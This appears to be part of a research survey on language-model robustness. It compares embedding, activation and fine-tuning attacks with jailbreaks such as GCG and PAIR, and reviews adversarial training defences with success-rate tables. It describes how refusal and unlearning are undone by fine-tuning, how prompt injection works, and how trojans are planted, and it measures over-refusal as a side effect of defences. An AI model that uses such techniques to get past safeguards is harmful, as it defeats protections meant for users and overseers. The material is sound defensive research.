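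Image researchers have long compared defences by testing them against small, bounded changes to pixels. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe this as a common standard that a classifier had to meet to be secure, though meeting it wasn't enough. Research on language models mostly drops the bound, because any input might lead to a harmful answer, and this makes defences harder to compare. Rando and colleagues recommend returning to narrower, well-defined problems when the aim is scientific understanding, but they admit that the bounded problem for images is still unsolved after a decade.

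The number of optimisation steps is another possible measure of effort. It is easy to record but depends more on the attacker's skill. A defence can make the gradient less useful without removing the harmful vectors. It will then look strong until someone finds a better optimiser, as probably happened with circuit breakers. A fair curve would show the best result from several optimisers and starting points at each number of steps. The same caution applies to the radius, because no one can find $\epsilon_i$ exactly. A search only gives a radius that is large enough, so the measured curve is a lower bound.

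Each model must also get the same number of judged outputs. Judging 20 outputs instead of one raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 with circuit breakers from 51.7% to 100%. That increase is larger than the gap between R2D2 and Mistral Instruct, so if one model got 20 outputs and another got one, the difference in their success rates could come mostly from the number of outputs.

### Cheap tests for 33 models

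Developers who offer a model only through an API may not care how it ranks under embedding attacks, but they might still use such attacks if the results predicted how well the model resists text attacks. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tested whether embedding attacks predict this, using 33 open models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters. These included R2D2, models with circuit breakers, and models trained on perturbed embeddings or activations.

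To simulate a determined attacker, Beyer and colleagues combined six text attacks, including GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a collection of human-written jailbreaks. The attacks produced 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. A request counted as a success if at least one prompt led to an answer that two judges agreed was harmful. The study included more than seven million attempts.

They then measured how well three tests that take little compute predicted the result: sending the plain request, prefilling the answer, and attacking the embeddings. They used rank correlation, which measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models, and linear correlation, which measures how closely the results follow a straight line. Both are 1 for a perfect match.

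Plain requests best predicted how models ranked under the combined text attacks. Across model families, the rank correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the embedding attack and 0.79 for prefilling. The embedding attack better predicted the size of the differences between models, with a linear correlation of up to 0.87. Plain requests predict these differences poorly because they succeed less than 5% of the time on all but the weakest models, so very different models all score near zero.

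Because of the same bunching, the best test depends on the number of requests. With fewer than about 50, a robust model may well answer none of the plain requests and so tie with every other robust model. The embedding attack succeeds more often and ranks the models better. With more requests, small differences in the plain success rate become visible. Time matters little in choosing between these two tests, since an embedding attack takes about 5 seconds per request and a plain request about one. The six text attacks take 1,731 seconds, or nearly half an hour.

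These results support using embedding attacks as a quick test, but they are weaker evidence that robustness to embedding attacks and robustness to text attacks go together. The 33 models range from those with little safety training to those with several layers of it, and almost any measure of willingness to help with harmful requests should rank such a set roughly correctly. To learn whether embedding attacks show anything more, we would have to compare models that refuse plain requests equally often and see whether those that better resist embedding attacks also better resist text attacks.

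R2D2 and Llama 3 8B are one such pair. R2D2 resisted the embedding attack by Zou and colleagues much better than Llama 3 did, but their most successful text attack had a success rate of 68.7% on R2D2 and only 44.5% on Llama 3. A developer who relied on the embedding attack would have picked the model that was easier to break with text. One pair doesn't disprove a correlation across 33 models, but R2D2 is the clearest case of a model trained on adversarial text, and a misleading test would matter most for such models.

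### Bounded attacks on unlearned models

Che and colleagues asked the same question with attacks that were less likely to break every model. Most of their models had been through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone build a weapon. They applied eight unlearning methods, including circuit breaking, to Llama 3 8B. They saved each model at eight stages of training, which gave them 64 models, and added one that other researchers had released. They measured the knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

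The tests used five text attacks and six tampering attacks on each model. "Tampering" is the paper's term for attacks that change activations or weights. Two of the tampering attacks perturbed vectors, with a limit on the size of the change. One perturbed the embeddings of a fixed line of instructions that came before every question, and the other perturbed that line's activations at layer 5. The other four either pruned the model, removing the least important 15% of its weights, or fine-tuned it on harmless or hazardous text.

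Every attack was universal, to guard against the forced answers that Fort described. A related test by Schwinn and colleagues suggests that this precaution works. On the model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter, universal perturbations succeeded on 28.6% of new questions, compared with 30.9% of the questions used in the search.

Models that were more vulnerable to the two vector attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the paper, lists the correlations and the average effect of each attack compared with the text attacks:

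| Tampering attack | Correlation with text attacks | Average effect relative to text attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding perturbation | 0.58 | 0.99 times |
| Activation perturbation | 0.66 | 2.94 times |
| Pruning | 0.87 | 0.17 times |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | 0.84 | 1.72 times |
| Best fine-tuning on target material | −0.16 | 8.12 times |

A correlation of 0.58 means that the embedding attack accounts for about a third of the variation between models in their vulnerability to text attacks, and 0.66 means a little under half. The weakest attack was the best predictor of the order of the models, and the strongest did not predict it at all. This looks like the same problem as with unbounded embedding attacks, where an attack that succeeds against nearly every model leaves few differences to measure.

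These correlations probably overstate the evidence. Eight stages of one training run resemble each other, so the 65 models amount to far fewer independent cases, as Che and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried a confidential text attack from the UK AI Security Institute that the developers of the defences had not seen. Its success still correlated clearly with that of pruning and harmless fine-tuning, but more weakly with that of the other tampering attacks. The text attacks predicted each other much better than vector attacks did, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97.

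*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers a possible reason for the weaker link. The researchers divided eight language models into three groups by size, optimised vectors on one model and tried them on the others in its group. The vectors almost never worked on the other models, although the optimisation was often unstable. On image classifiers, attacks on the pixels carried over between models, but attacks on hidden layers did not, even between models with the same architecture. Text attacks may therefore exploit weaknesses that many models share, while vector attacks may exploit details of a single model. A simpler explanation is that two models can represent the same idea with different numbers, so a vector copied from one may mean nothing in the other, even if both have the same weakness.

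Unlearning also differs from refusal, since it should leave a model unable to answer, not just unwilling. Che and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. The nine included models with circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, as well as one trained to comply with every request.

This time they found no clear correlation between the tampering attacks and the five text attacks, but with only nine models they could easily have missed a real correlation. The tampering attacks did correlate well with Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation, but that result comes from the same nine models. Che and colleagues describe none of the nine as trained on adversarial text, so we can't tell from either result whether an embedding attack would reliably predict how well a model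 like R2D2 resists text attacks.

### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning had larger effects than any other attack in the study, including both vector attacks. After unlearning, the best version from each of the eight methods scored between 24% and 32% on the biology test, close to chance. The most successful text attack raised these scores by 1 to 14 percentage points. The most successful tampering attack raised seven of the eight scores by 31 to 47 points, and several ended close to the 70% Llama 3 scored before unlearning. With circuit breaking, for example, the score was 26% with no attack, 28% after the best text attack and 66% after the best tampering attack.

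Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 steps, although their listed settings include some runs of 25 to 50 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 passages of harmless biology restored more than 25 points. An attacker wouldn't need hazardous material, because the knowledge was evidently still in the model and a small change to the weights brought it back.

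The only effective method was TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and limited the gain to 8 points. But it also damaged the model so badly that its conversation score fell from 0.78 to 0.12, on a scale where the lowest possible score is 0.1.

Refusal is no harder to remove. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including five defended versions of Llama 3 8B, one with circuit breakers and another with latent adversarial training. All 21 reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 under their worst attack. TAR again did slightly better than the rest, but its score on a general knowledge test had dropped from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Size gave no protection either. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B model.

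Defences against fine-tuning have tended to prove weaker than their developers claimed. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, while in tests by other researchers the best defences withstood several hundred.

### Is the embedding gap worth closing?

Protecting an open-weight model's embeddings adds very little to its direct security, because anyone can fine-tune the model instead. Even if training made Llama 3 immune to every change in its embeddings, someone who wanted harmful answers could fine-tune it for a few minutes on a few dozen harmful examples and get a model that complies permanently. The protection would still remove the easier attack, since embedding attacks need less memory and no harmful examples.

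A narrow exception is a server that accepts embedding vectors from users but doesn't give them access to the weights, a setup vLLM allows. Users can't fine-tune the model there, so resistance to embedding attacks would protect it directly. An attacker who couldn't compute gradients might still use the random noise of Dubey and colleagues, which doesn't require them.

The better reason to close the gap is that doing so may make models safer against text attacks. Engineers design buildings to carry several times the expected load, and Che and colleagues similarly propose testing models with attacks more powerful than any real user could mount. *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper, 2025) argues that resistance to tampering should be a main goal for closed models as well as open ones. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the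 65 unlearned models, and at least as well as the confidential text attack on 60. A developer who knows what fine-tuning can extract from a model therefore has a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might extract.

For current models, that estimate is usually too cautious to help much. If fine-tuning recovers nearly everything from every model, a developer has reason to assume that no safeguard will hold, but can't use the result to choose which of two models to release. Bounded attacks on embeddings and activations are more useful for that choice, because some models withstand them better than others.

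Embedding attacks can't replace text attacks as tests, though. An embedding attack that appends vectors leaves the request unchanged, so a good score against it is not evidence that a model will resist attacks that rewrite the request, such as PAIR and TAP.

Vector attacks seem to work best as one test among several. Che and colleagues used the results of a few attacks to predict how a model would do against the most successful text attack. When they chose four attacks from all types, their predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the outcomes, compared with 0.77 when they chose only text attacks. The set of three attacks with the smallest error combined the embedding attack with two text attacks, PAIR and BEAST, though several other sets came very close.

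## Training on perturbed embeddings and its effect on text attacks

An embedding attack takes seconds, compared with minutes for GCG, which makes it fast enough to run inside the training loop. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues asked whether a model trained to refuse despite small changes to its embeddings would also refuse under text attacks. This is the reverse of the question about R2D2, and more experiments have tested it because several groups have since repeated the training.

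### CAT and CAPO

The first of their two methods, CAT, attacks each harmful request $x$ in ten steps:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^t)\big)\Big).$$

Each step makes the harmful answer $\hat y$ more likely, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ shortens any token's perturbation that is longer than the radius $\epsilon$. For the models with 7 billion parameters, the radius was 5% to 7.5% of the average length of a token embedding. For two smaller models, the paper's main text gives 10%, but its list of settings for CAT gives 30%.

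Write $\delta^*$ for the finished perturbation, $y$ for a fixed one-sentence refusal and $(x_u,y_u)$ for an ordinary request and its answer. The training loss is then

$$L_{\text{CAT}}=-\tfrac12\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)+\tfrac12\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u).$$

The first term of CAT's loss makes refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third keeps the model useful by training it on seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request. R2D2's loss has the same three parts, but its second term, the away loss, levels off once the harmful answer is improbable. CAT's second term keeps falling as that probability approaches zero, so Xhonneux and colleagues added a cut-off, past which further decreases count for almost nothing. They also tried R2D2's version but couldn't find settings that made a model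 both robust and useful.

The second method, CAPO, compares the model with its original version, $p_0$. It measures how far training has shifted the balance between refusing and complying,

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad L_{\text{CAPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the loss is lowest at $h=2$, where the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer are about 7.4 times their original value. The loss rises again at higher $h$, and this limit lets CAPO train without ordinary conversations. Only the model being trained receives the perturbed request, because training became unstable when the original model received it too.

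CAT and CAPO each need 10 forward and 10 backward passes per adversarial example, while R2D2 needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward. Over a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million passes for R2D2, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. These totals match their formulas, except for an error of about 1% in CAT's. R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes as CAPO, which is the ratio they headline, and about 700 times as many as CAT.

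R2D2's total may be too high, though. At the measured speed, R2D2 would take about 870 hours on one A100 processor, but Mazeika and colleagues reported 16 hours on eight, or 128 processor-hours. Even by that lower figure, R2D2 uses more than 180 times as much processor time as CAT, which takes about 42 minutes.

### Results on text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested each model on 40 HarmBench requests. The last column of the table is for the attack that puts 64 examples of answered requests before the harmful one.

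| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 85% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 0% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 42% |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% |
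| Zephyr 7B | None | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Protection from CAT carried over well to GCG, AutoDAN and the 64-example attack. It was less consistent against PAIR, which rewrites the request. CAT did not reduce PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-mini and reduced it only a little on Mistral, but cut it from 87.5% to 10% on Zephyr. The paper's table labels the trained Zephyr as CAPO, but the paper's text and settings describe CAT. With 40 requests, a single request changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

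These results are more convincing than those for R2D2 because Xhonneux and colleagues ran a control experiment, training Gemma and Phi-3-mini with CAPO's loss but no perturbations. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-mini, a change of one request in each case. With perturbations, it had fallen by 52.5 and 25 points. The benefit therefore came from the perturbations and not from extra refusal training, at least for CAPO and GCG. Training with a single attack step worked as well as training with ten, cutting GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points.

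Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss that a continuous attack reaches on a model and the loss that GCG reaches. They don't give the number of models, but their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with four. All the models were versions of Gemma trained with CAPO under different settings, so the correlation is weak evidence that the relationship holds across models from different developers.

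### Repeating the training

Later attempts at CAT have given mixed results. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training on four models, again testing on 40 requests. GCG succeeded on 22.5% of requests to Zephyr and 32.5% to Mistral, well above the 5% and 17.5% originally reported. On Llama 2, it succeeded 32.5% of the time both with and without the training. On Llama 3 8B, its success rate rose from 10% to 22.5% with the training, a difference of only five requests.

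Fu and Wang got better results with CAT, testing 100 requests and averaging over five tries at each. CAT cut GCG's success rate from 84.6% to 12.6% on Vicuna and from 74.6% to 7.4% on Mistral. It also cut PAIR's success rate on Mistral from 56% to 12.2%, where Xhonneux and colleagues had found little change. But Mistral became much less useful. Before training, a language model judge preferred its answers to those of an older reference model 91% of the time, and afterwards only 16% of the time. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this preference rate fell only from 91% to 77%, but GCG still succeeded 20.6% of the time after training. The studies probably disagree partly because the researchers accepted different losses of usefulness.

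Over-refusal is hard to judge from the original paper. The CAT version of Zephyr answered nearly all of the 40 harmless commands that R2D2 had handled poorly. But it refused 217 of 5,700 multiple-choice questions posed in the chat template, not far below R2D2's 308. Phi-3-mini with CAT answered only 65% of the harmless commands.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make the trained models more robust by concentrating on the examples where the attack does best. They replaced the average of the losses $L_1,\dots,L_n$ in a batch with an expression of the form

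$$\tau\,\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{L_i/\tau}\Big),$$

which is close to the average when $\tau$ is large and to the highest loss when $\tau$ is small. One version, which recalculates $\tau$ at every step, lowered the average ASR of CAPO on Mistral from 44.1% to 20.6% with little loss of usefulness. On Zephyr it lowered the average from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%.

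### The small-radius puzzle

It isn't obvious why training on perturbed embeddings should work against text attacks. The subset argument can't explain it, because the balls that CAT searches contain none of GCG's suffixes.

The balls are also too small to cover most changes of wording. Two embeddings of equal length $r$ at an angle $\varphi$ are $r\sqrt{2(1-\cos\varphi)}$ apart. For that distance to be at most 5% of $r$, their cosine must be at least 0.9987, so they must point in almost exactly the same direction. A ball of that radius may well contain no other token's embedding. At a radius of 10% of $r$, the cosine must still be at least 0.995.

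One plausible explanation is that training widens the model's margin for refusal. CAT moves every token of the request at once, in the worst direction in thousands of dimensions, and these small changes add up. To keep refusing, the model has to become less sensitive to changes in general, as when the rule $t(e)$ replaced $s(e)$ in the four-token example. A suffix then has to produce a larger effect to prevent refusal, even though it changes the input at positions outside the request. This would also explain why PAIR can still succeed, since a rewritten request may be far from anything the model has learned to refuse.

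### A theory for linear transformers

Fu and Wang proved a similar result for a much simpler model, a linear transformer, which has attention but no softmax. Each prompt contains $N$ examples of a regression task, each an input $x_i$ with its value $y_i=w^\top x_i$, followed by a new input whose value the model has to predict. The model multiplies each input by an embedding matrix $W^E$.

During training, an attacker may move the embedding of every example by up to $\epsilon$. In the test, the attacker instead changes the last $M$ inputs, by up to $\rho$ each, before the model embeds them. This stands in for an adversarial suffix. If $R$ is the model's expected squared error under the worst such attack, then

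$$R\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. Since the training radius $\epsilon$ appears only in the denominator, increasing it makes the bound on the error smaller.

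Their formula for the trained model suggests why. To make a prediction, the model multiplies by the inverse of a matrix, and training on perturbed embeddings adds a multiple of $\epsilon^2$ to that matrix's diagonal before the inversion. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, also adds to the diagonal to make predictions less sensitive to changes in the data. The model relies less on each example, which helps whether an attacker changes the example's embedding or the input that produces it.

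Fu and Wang's theory describes a setting quite different from a chatbot attacked with GCG. The attacker in the theory changes the inputs continuously, while GCG replaces one token with another. That attacker also tries to make a numerical prediction less accurate, whereas a jailbreak has to produce one particular kind of answer. Finally, Fu and Wang minimised an upper bound on the training loss, instead of the loss itself, to get a solution they could write down.

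The theory is also weak for small radii. If $\epsilon$ is 5% of $\sigma_{\min}$, then $\epsilon^4$ adds about six parts in a million to the denominator, so the bound hardly changes. A small radius can change the bound substantially only if some singular values are about as small as the radius. The bound also uses the embedding matrix at the end of training, which may depend on the radius.

Evidence from real models doesn't settle whether a larger perturbation radius helps. Fu and Wang kept the radius fixed in their experiments. Xhonneux and colleagues varied it on Gemma, but they report in the main text that larger radii made the model more robust and less useful, and describe the opposite trend in the appendix.

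Fu and Wang tested the other half of the theory, that the bound is lowest when no singular value is very large or very small, by adding a penalty on the variance of the singular values. They called the result ER-CAT. On Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% with CAT to 15.6% with ER-CAT, and PAIR's fell from 13.4% to 4.6%. On Vicuna, text attacks succeeded slightly more often against ER-CAT than against CAT, but the model won 65% of comparisons with the reference model, up from 37% with CAT. On Llama 3.1 8B, ER-CAT was clearly less useful, winning 30% instead of 46%.

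These gains may have little to do with singular values. ER-CAT also gives the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in CAT, and the lower weight alone could make a model more useful. When Fu and Wang varied the strength of the penalty fivefold, robustness and usefulness showed no clear trend. They suggest that their optimiser, which rescales gradients, hides the effect.

### Combining text and embeddings

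PAIR's success against some CAT models suggests that perturbed embeddings can't stand in for every kind of text. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues drew this conclusion in *MixAT* (2025) and combined the two kinds of training. Their method first rewrites a harmful request with PAP, an attack that follows a list of preset strategies, and then searches a small ball around the embeddings of the rewritten version. In symbols, the perturbation set is

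$$\{\,E(x')+\delta\;:\;x'\in\mathcal R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\,\},$$

where $\mathcal R(x)$ contains the rewritten requests. Some training batches use these combined attacks, and the rest use perturbations of the plain request.

They also trained models on rewritten text alone and on perturbed embeddings alone. The table below shows the results for Zephyr 7B. "Either" means that each batch uses one or the other, but never both. The second-to-last row counts the requests on which at least one attack succeeded, and the last row gives the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model answered.

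| Attack | No defence | Text only | CAT | Either | MixAT | MixAT with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 17.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| PAP | 87.5% | 2.5% | 25% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | 85% | 5% | 27.5% | 10% | 0% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 97.5% | 15% | 55% | 15% | 0% | 5% |
| AutoDAN | 90% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 85% | 55% | 12.5% | 10% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | 100% | 57.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 5% | 2.5% |
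| At least one | 100% | 77.5% | 67.5% | 22.5% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Safe prompts answered | 98.8% | 94.0% | 50.0% | 47.2% | 74.0% | 56.4% |

Training on rewritten text protected well against other rewriting attacks but poorly against GCG and human jailbreaks. CAT was generally stronger against GCG and human jailbreaks than against rewriting attacks. On Llama 3 8B, it lowered PAP's success rate from 45% to 30% but did not protect against PAIR or TAP. PAIR succeeded 70% of the time with CAT and 67.5% without it, and TAP succeeded 47.5% of the time either way.

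Training on both rewritten text and perturbed embeddings removed most of the failures. Perturbing the embeddings of the rewritten text, as MixAT does, made the model only slightly more robust than alternating between the two kinds of training, but the model answered far more of the safe prompts. Adding GCG suffixes to the training texts halved the remaining failures at eight times the cost, which *MixAT* describes as too high for practical use. CAT's low score on safe prompts suggests that part of its protection comes from over-refusal. The model trained only on text answered almost as many of these prompts as the original model, though it was easier to attack with GCG.

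### Requests that training never covered

MixAT's failure rate did not stay low under a new text attack. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that adversarial training can fail because the search misses the worst perturbation of a request or because the training data lacks whole kinds of request. Researchers have worked mostly on the search. Hu and colleagues blame the data for failures such as a model refusing a request but answering it when it is reworded in the past tense or translated into another language. They cite earlier work for these examples and didn't test them.

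Hu and colleagues looked for missing requests with a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text. Given the opening of a harmful answer, the model writes prompts that might have led to it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training data, kept the 16 that worked best, and ran CAT on those prompts' embeddings. They call this distributional adversarial training (DAT). The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on 100 requests from a different benchmark. "Inpainting" is an attack with prompts from the diffusion model, and "random edits" scrambles letters and capitals up to 1,000 times per request.

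| Attack | No defence | CAT | MixAT with GCG | Diffusion text only | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, 1,000 answers | 33% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| GCG | 39% | 4% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| PAIR | 30% | 13% | 3% | 13% | 8% |
| Random edits | 99% | 0% | 2% | 88% | 0% |
| Inpainting | 98% | 88% | 77% | 23% | 32% |
| At least one | 100% | 88% | 77% | 88% | 36% |

Inpainting defeated every earlier defence in the comparison. It has many chances to succeed, because an attack counts as successful if any of its prompts works. But the number of attempts alone doesn't explain its success against CAT, which never failed in 1,000 answers to the plain request. The new prompts must therefore exploit a weakness that CAT didn't cover.

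DAT's score on inpainting is less impressive than it looks, because its training prompts came from the same diffusion model as the test prompts. The test therefore measures protection against a familiar kind of text, much as testing R2D2 with GCG does. However, the requests were new, and DAT also held up against the other attacks. In a separate comparison of training prompts, training on the 16 most effective per behaviour stopped inpainting on 78% of requests, while training on the 16 least effective stopped it on 39%.

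In this experiment, Hu and colleagues set the radius to ten million for both CAT and DAT, which is no limit in practice, and restricted the attack only by its number of steps. Perturbations could then turn a request into any other text of the same length, so a model that withstood all of them would withstand every rewording of that length. CAT still failed on 88% of requests. A search of 20 steps from the original request covers very little of this space, so removing the limit allows more perturbations without making the model safe against all of them.

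### Prompt injection

*SecPO* has the least favourable result for continuous training, in the different setting of prompt injection. There, the user is harmless and the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The model should carry out the user's task and ignore those instructions.

The *SecPO* experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B with ten trainable vectors inserted into each malicious instruction. The vectors went either at random points, between sentences, or at the end, and the attack ran for five or ten steps. The six resulting models had attack success rates (ASRs) between 2.2% and 7.0%, compared with 1.8% for training on simple injections fixed in advance and 98.1% for the undefended model. Ten steps always gave a lower ASR than five, but could also make the model less capable. With vectors between sentences, ten steps lowered the ASR from 3.3%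 to 2.2%, while the score on a hard knowledge test dropped from 45.2% to 25.9%.

All of these rates come from six fixed templates of text injection, which is a favourable test for a model trained on fixed text. When attackers searched for injections that worked on that model, they succeeded 85% to 95% of the time. Such searches are the most important test, but the paper doesn't report them for the six continuous versions, which may have done better or worse than the fixed-text model. The finding also covers only one model and one training loss.

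The researchers then searched for text during training instead, with up to 240 tries per example. They combined this with a new loss in which, as in CAPO's, the original model receives the input without the attack. The search-based attacks then succeeded only 7% to 12% of the time. Training took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors. Searching for text therefore still takes the heavy computation that led Xhonneux and colleagues to use embeddings, but this is no longer prohibitive for an 8-billion-parameter model.

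### Embedding attacks on the trained models

Even training on perturbed embeddings doesn't protect a model against an unbounded embedding attack. Xhonneux and colleagues ran such an attack on their CAT and CAPO models, and the loss fell to zero on all of them, well below the level at which a model agrees to every harmful request. When they kept the attack within the radius used in training, the trained models resisted better than the originals. The test measured only whether a response opened by agreeing, not whether a harmful answer followed.

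With no limit on the size of the perturbation, following the gradient still led directly to a successful attack, so these models don't look strong merely because the search fails. R2D2's failures under an embedding attack also don't indicate a weakness specific to training on text, since models trained on embeddings fail too when the attacker can make large enough perturbations.

The later experiments didn't test whether adversarial training on text protects against embedding attacks. Fu and Wang, Zhang and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues evaluated their models only with text attacks, as did the comparisons in *MixAT* and *SecPO*. Two of these studies adversarially trained some models only on text and others with CAT, starting from the same base, which is close to the controlled comparison missing for R2D2. Running a bounded embedding attack at several radii on both the text-trained versions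 of Zephyr and Llama 3 and the original models would directly measure how much protection carries over from text to embeddings.

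## Training on perturbed activations

CAT perturbs only a model's embeddings. Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes the same kind of attack on the activations at one or more deeper layers. Casper and colleagues tried LAT on models of up to 7 billion parameters, to prepare them for inputs that developers hadn't thought of. They assumed the attacker had no access to activations, so they weren't trying to protect models against that kind of tampering.

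They reasoned that a network's layers gradually turn an input into more compressed and abstract features. Many different inputs may then cause a failure through similar activations. A developer who can't find any of those inputs may still be able to produce the activations directly.

### Untargeted LAT

Write $f_\ell$ for the part of the model up to layer $\ell$, as before, and $g_\ell$ for the rest. Casper and colleagues trained on

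$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\ell(f_\ell(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

This is the min-max problem from the first section with the perturbation moved from the input to layer $\ell$. The attack is untargeted because it only raises the loss on the desired output $y_i$ and doesn't aim for any particular mistake. Casper and colleagues also clipped the altered activations to the range they found in unaltered ones, to keep the attack in a part of the space that the model uses.

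They compared LAT with training on perturbed inputs, meaning pixels for an image classifier and embeddings for language models. They measured how much robustness each method added at each level of ordinary performance. On images, LAT's gain against 18 unfamiliar attacks was 68% larger than the gain from training on perturbed pixels. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT's gain against adversarial texts written by people was only 1.1% larger than the gain from training on perturbed embeddings.

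The experiments on Llama 2 7B perturbed activations at layer 4 of 32 and tested whether further training on harmless text made the model forget harmful text it had learned. Latent adversarial training (LAT) did better than embedding training on one dataset and about the same on the other. The model also contained planted trojans, which are secret triggers that produce a chosen output. LAT removed these better than embedding training on one dataset and worse on the other, and some settings of both methods made the trojans more persistent. The experiments included no jailbreaks, so they show little about refusal.

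### Targeted LAT against R2D2

Sheshadri and colleagues made the attack aim for a harmful answer. With $\hat y$ for the harmful answer and $y$ for the refusal, the attack on one layer looks for

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\Big[-\log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid f_\ell(x)+\delta\big)-\log\Big(1-p_\theta\big(y\mid f_\ell(x)+\delta\big)\Big)\Big].$$

These are the toward and away losses of refusal training with the two answers swapped. The model then trains on the original losses with $\delta^*$ applied to its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, because attacking several layers typically worked better than attacking one.

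Their comparison with R2D2 is better controlled than the one by Zou and colleagues. Every version in the table starts from the same chat model, Llama 2 7B, and builds on the same refusal training. The "Embeddings" version adds perturbed embeddings, following Xhonneux and colleagues, and the version in the last column also adds LAT. The rates are averages over three training runs.

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | R2D2 | Embeddings | Embeddings and LAT |
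|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 2.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 17.7% | 12.2% | 6.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 27.7% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2% | 11.1% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| GCG | 16.8% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Many examples with GCG | 20.8% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 97.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 96.2% |
| Passes relative to refusal training | 0 | 1 | 6,558 | 9 | 9 |

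LAT with embeddings matched or beat R2D2 on every attack except AutoPrompt, while using over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes and about 36 times less processor time. The two methods had similar over-refusal rates, and the difference of 2.4 percentage points is about the size of the variation between runs. The R2D2 model in this comparison refused far fewer harmless requests than the published R2D2 model did, but the two were tested on different requests.

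The last two columns are close, so most of the improvement over R2D2 may come from perturbing the embeddings. But this depends on the judge. The table uses StrongReject, which is based on GPT-4o. With the HarmBench judge, PAIR succeeded 18.0% of the time on R2D2, 17.7% on the model trained with perturbed embeddings and 5.0% on the model also trained with LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that in some cases most of the successes StrongReject counted may have been false positives.

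The table also includes a control that the published R2D2 model lacked. Adding suffixes found by search to refusal training cut GCG's success rate from 21.0% to 0.7%. The reductions for PAIR and prefilling were small compared with the variation between runs. These results fit the earlier evidence that R2D2 protects best against the attack it trains on.

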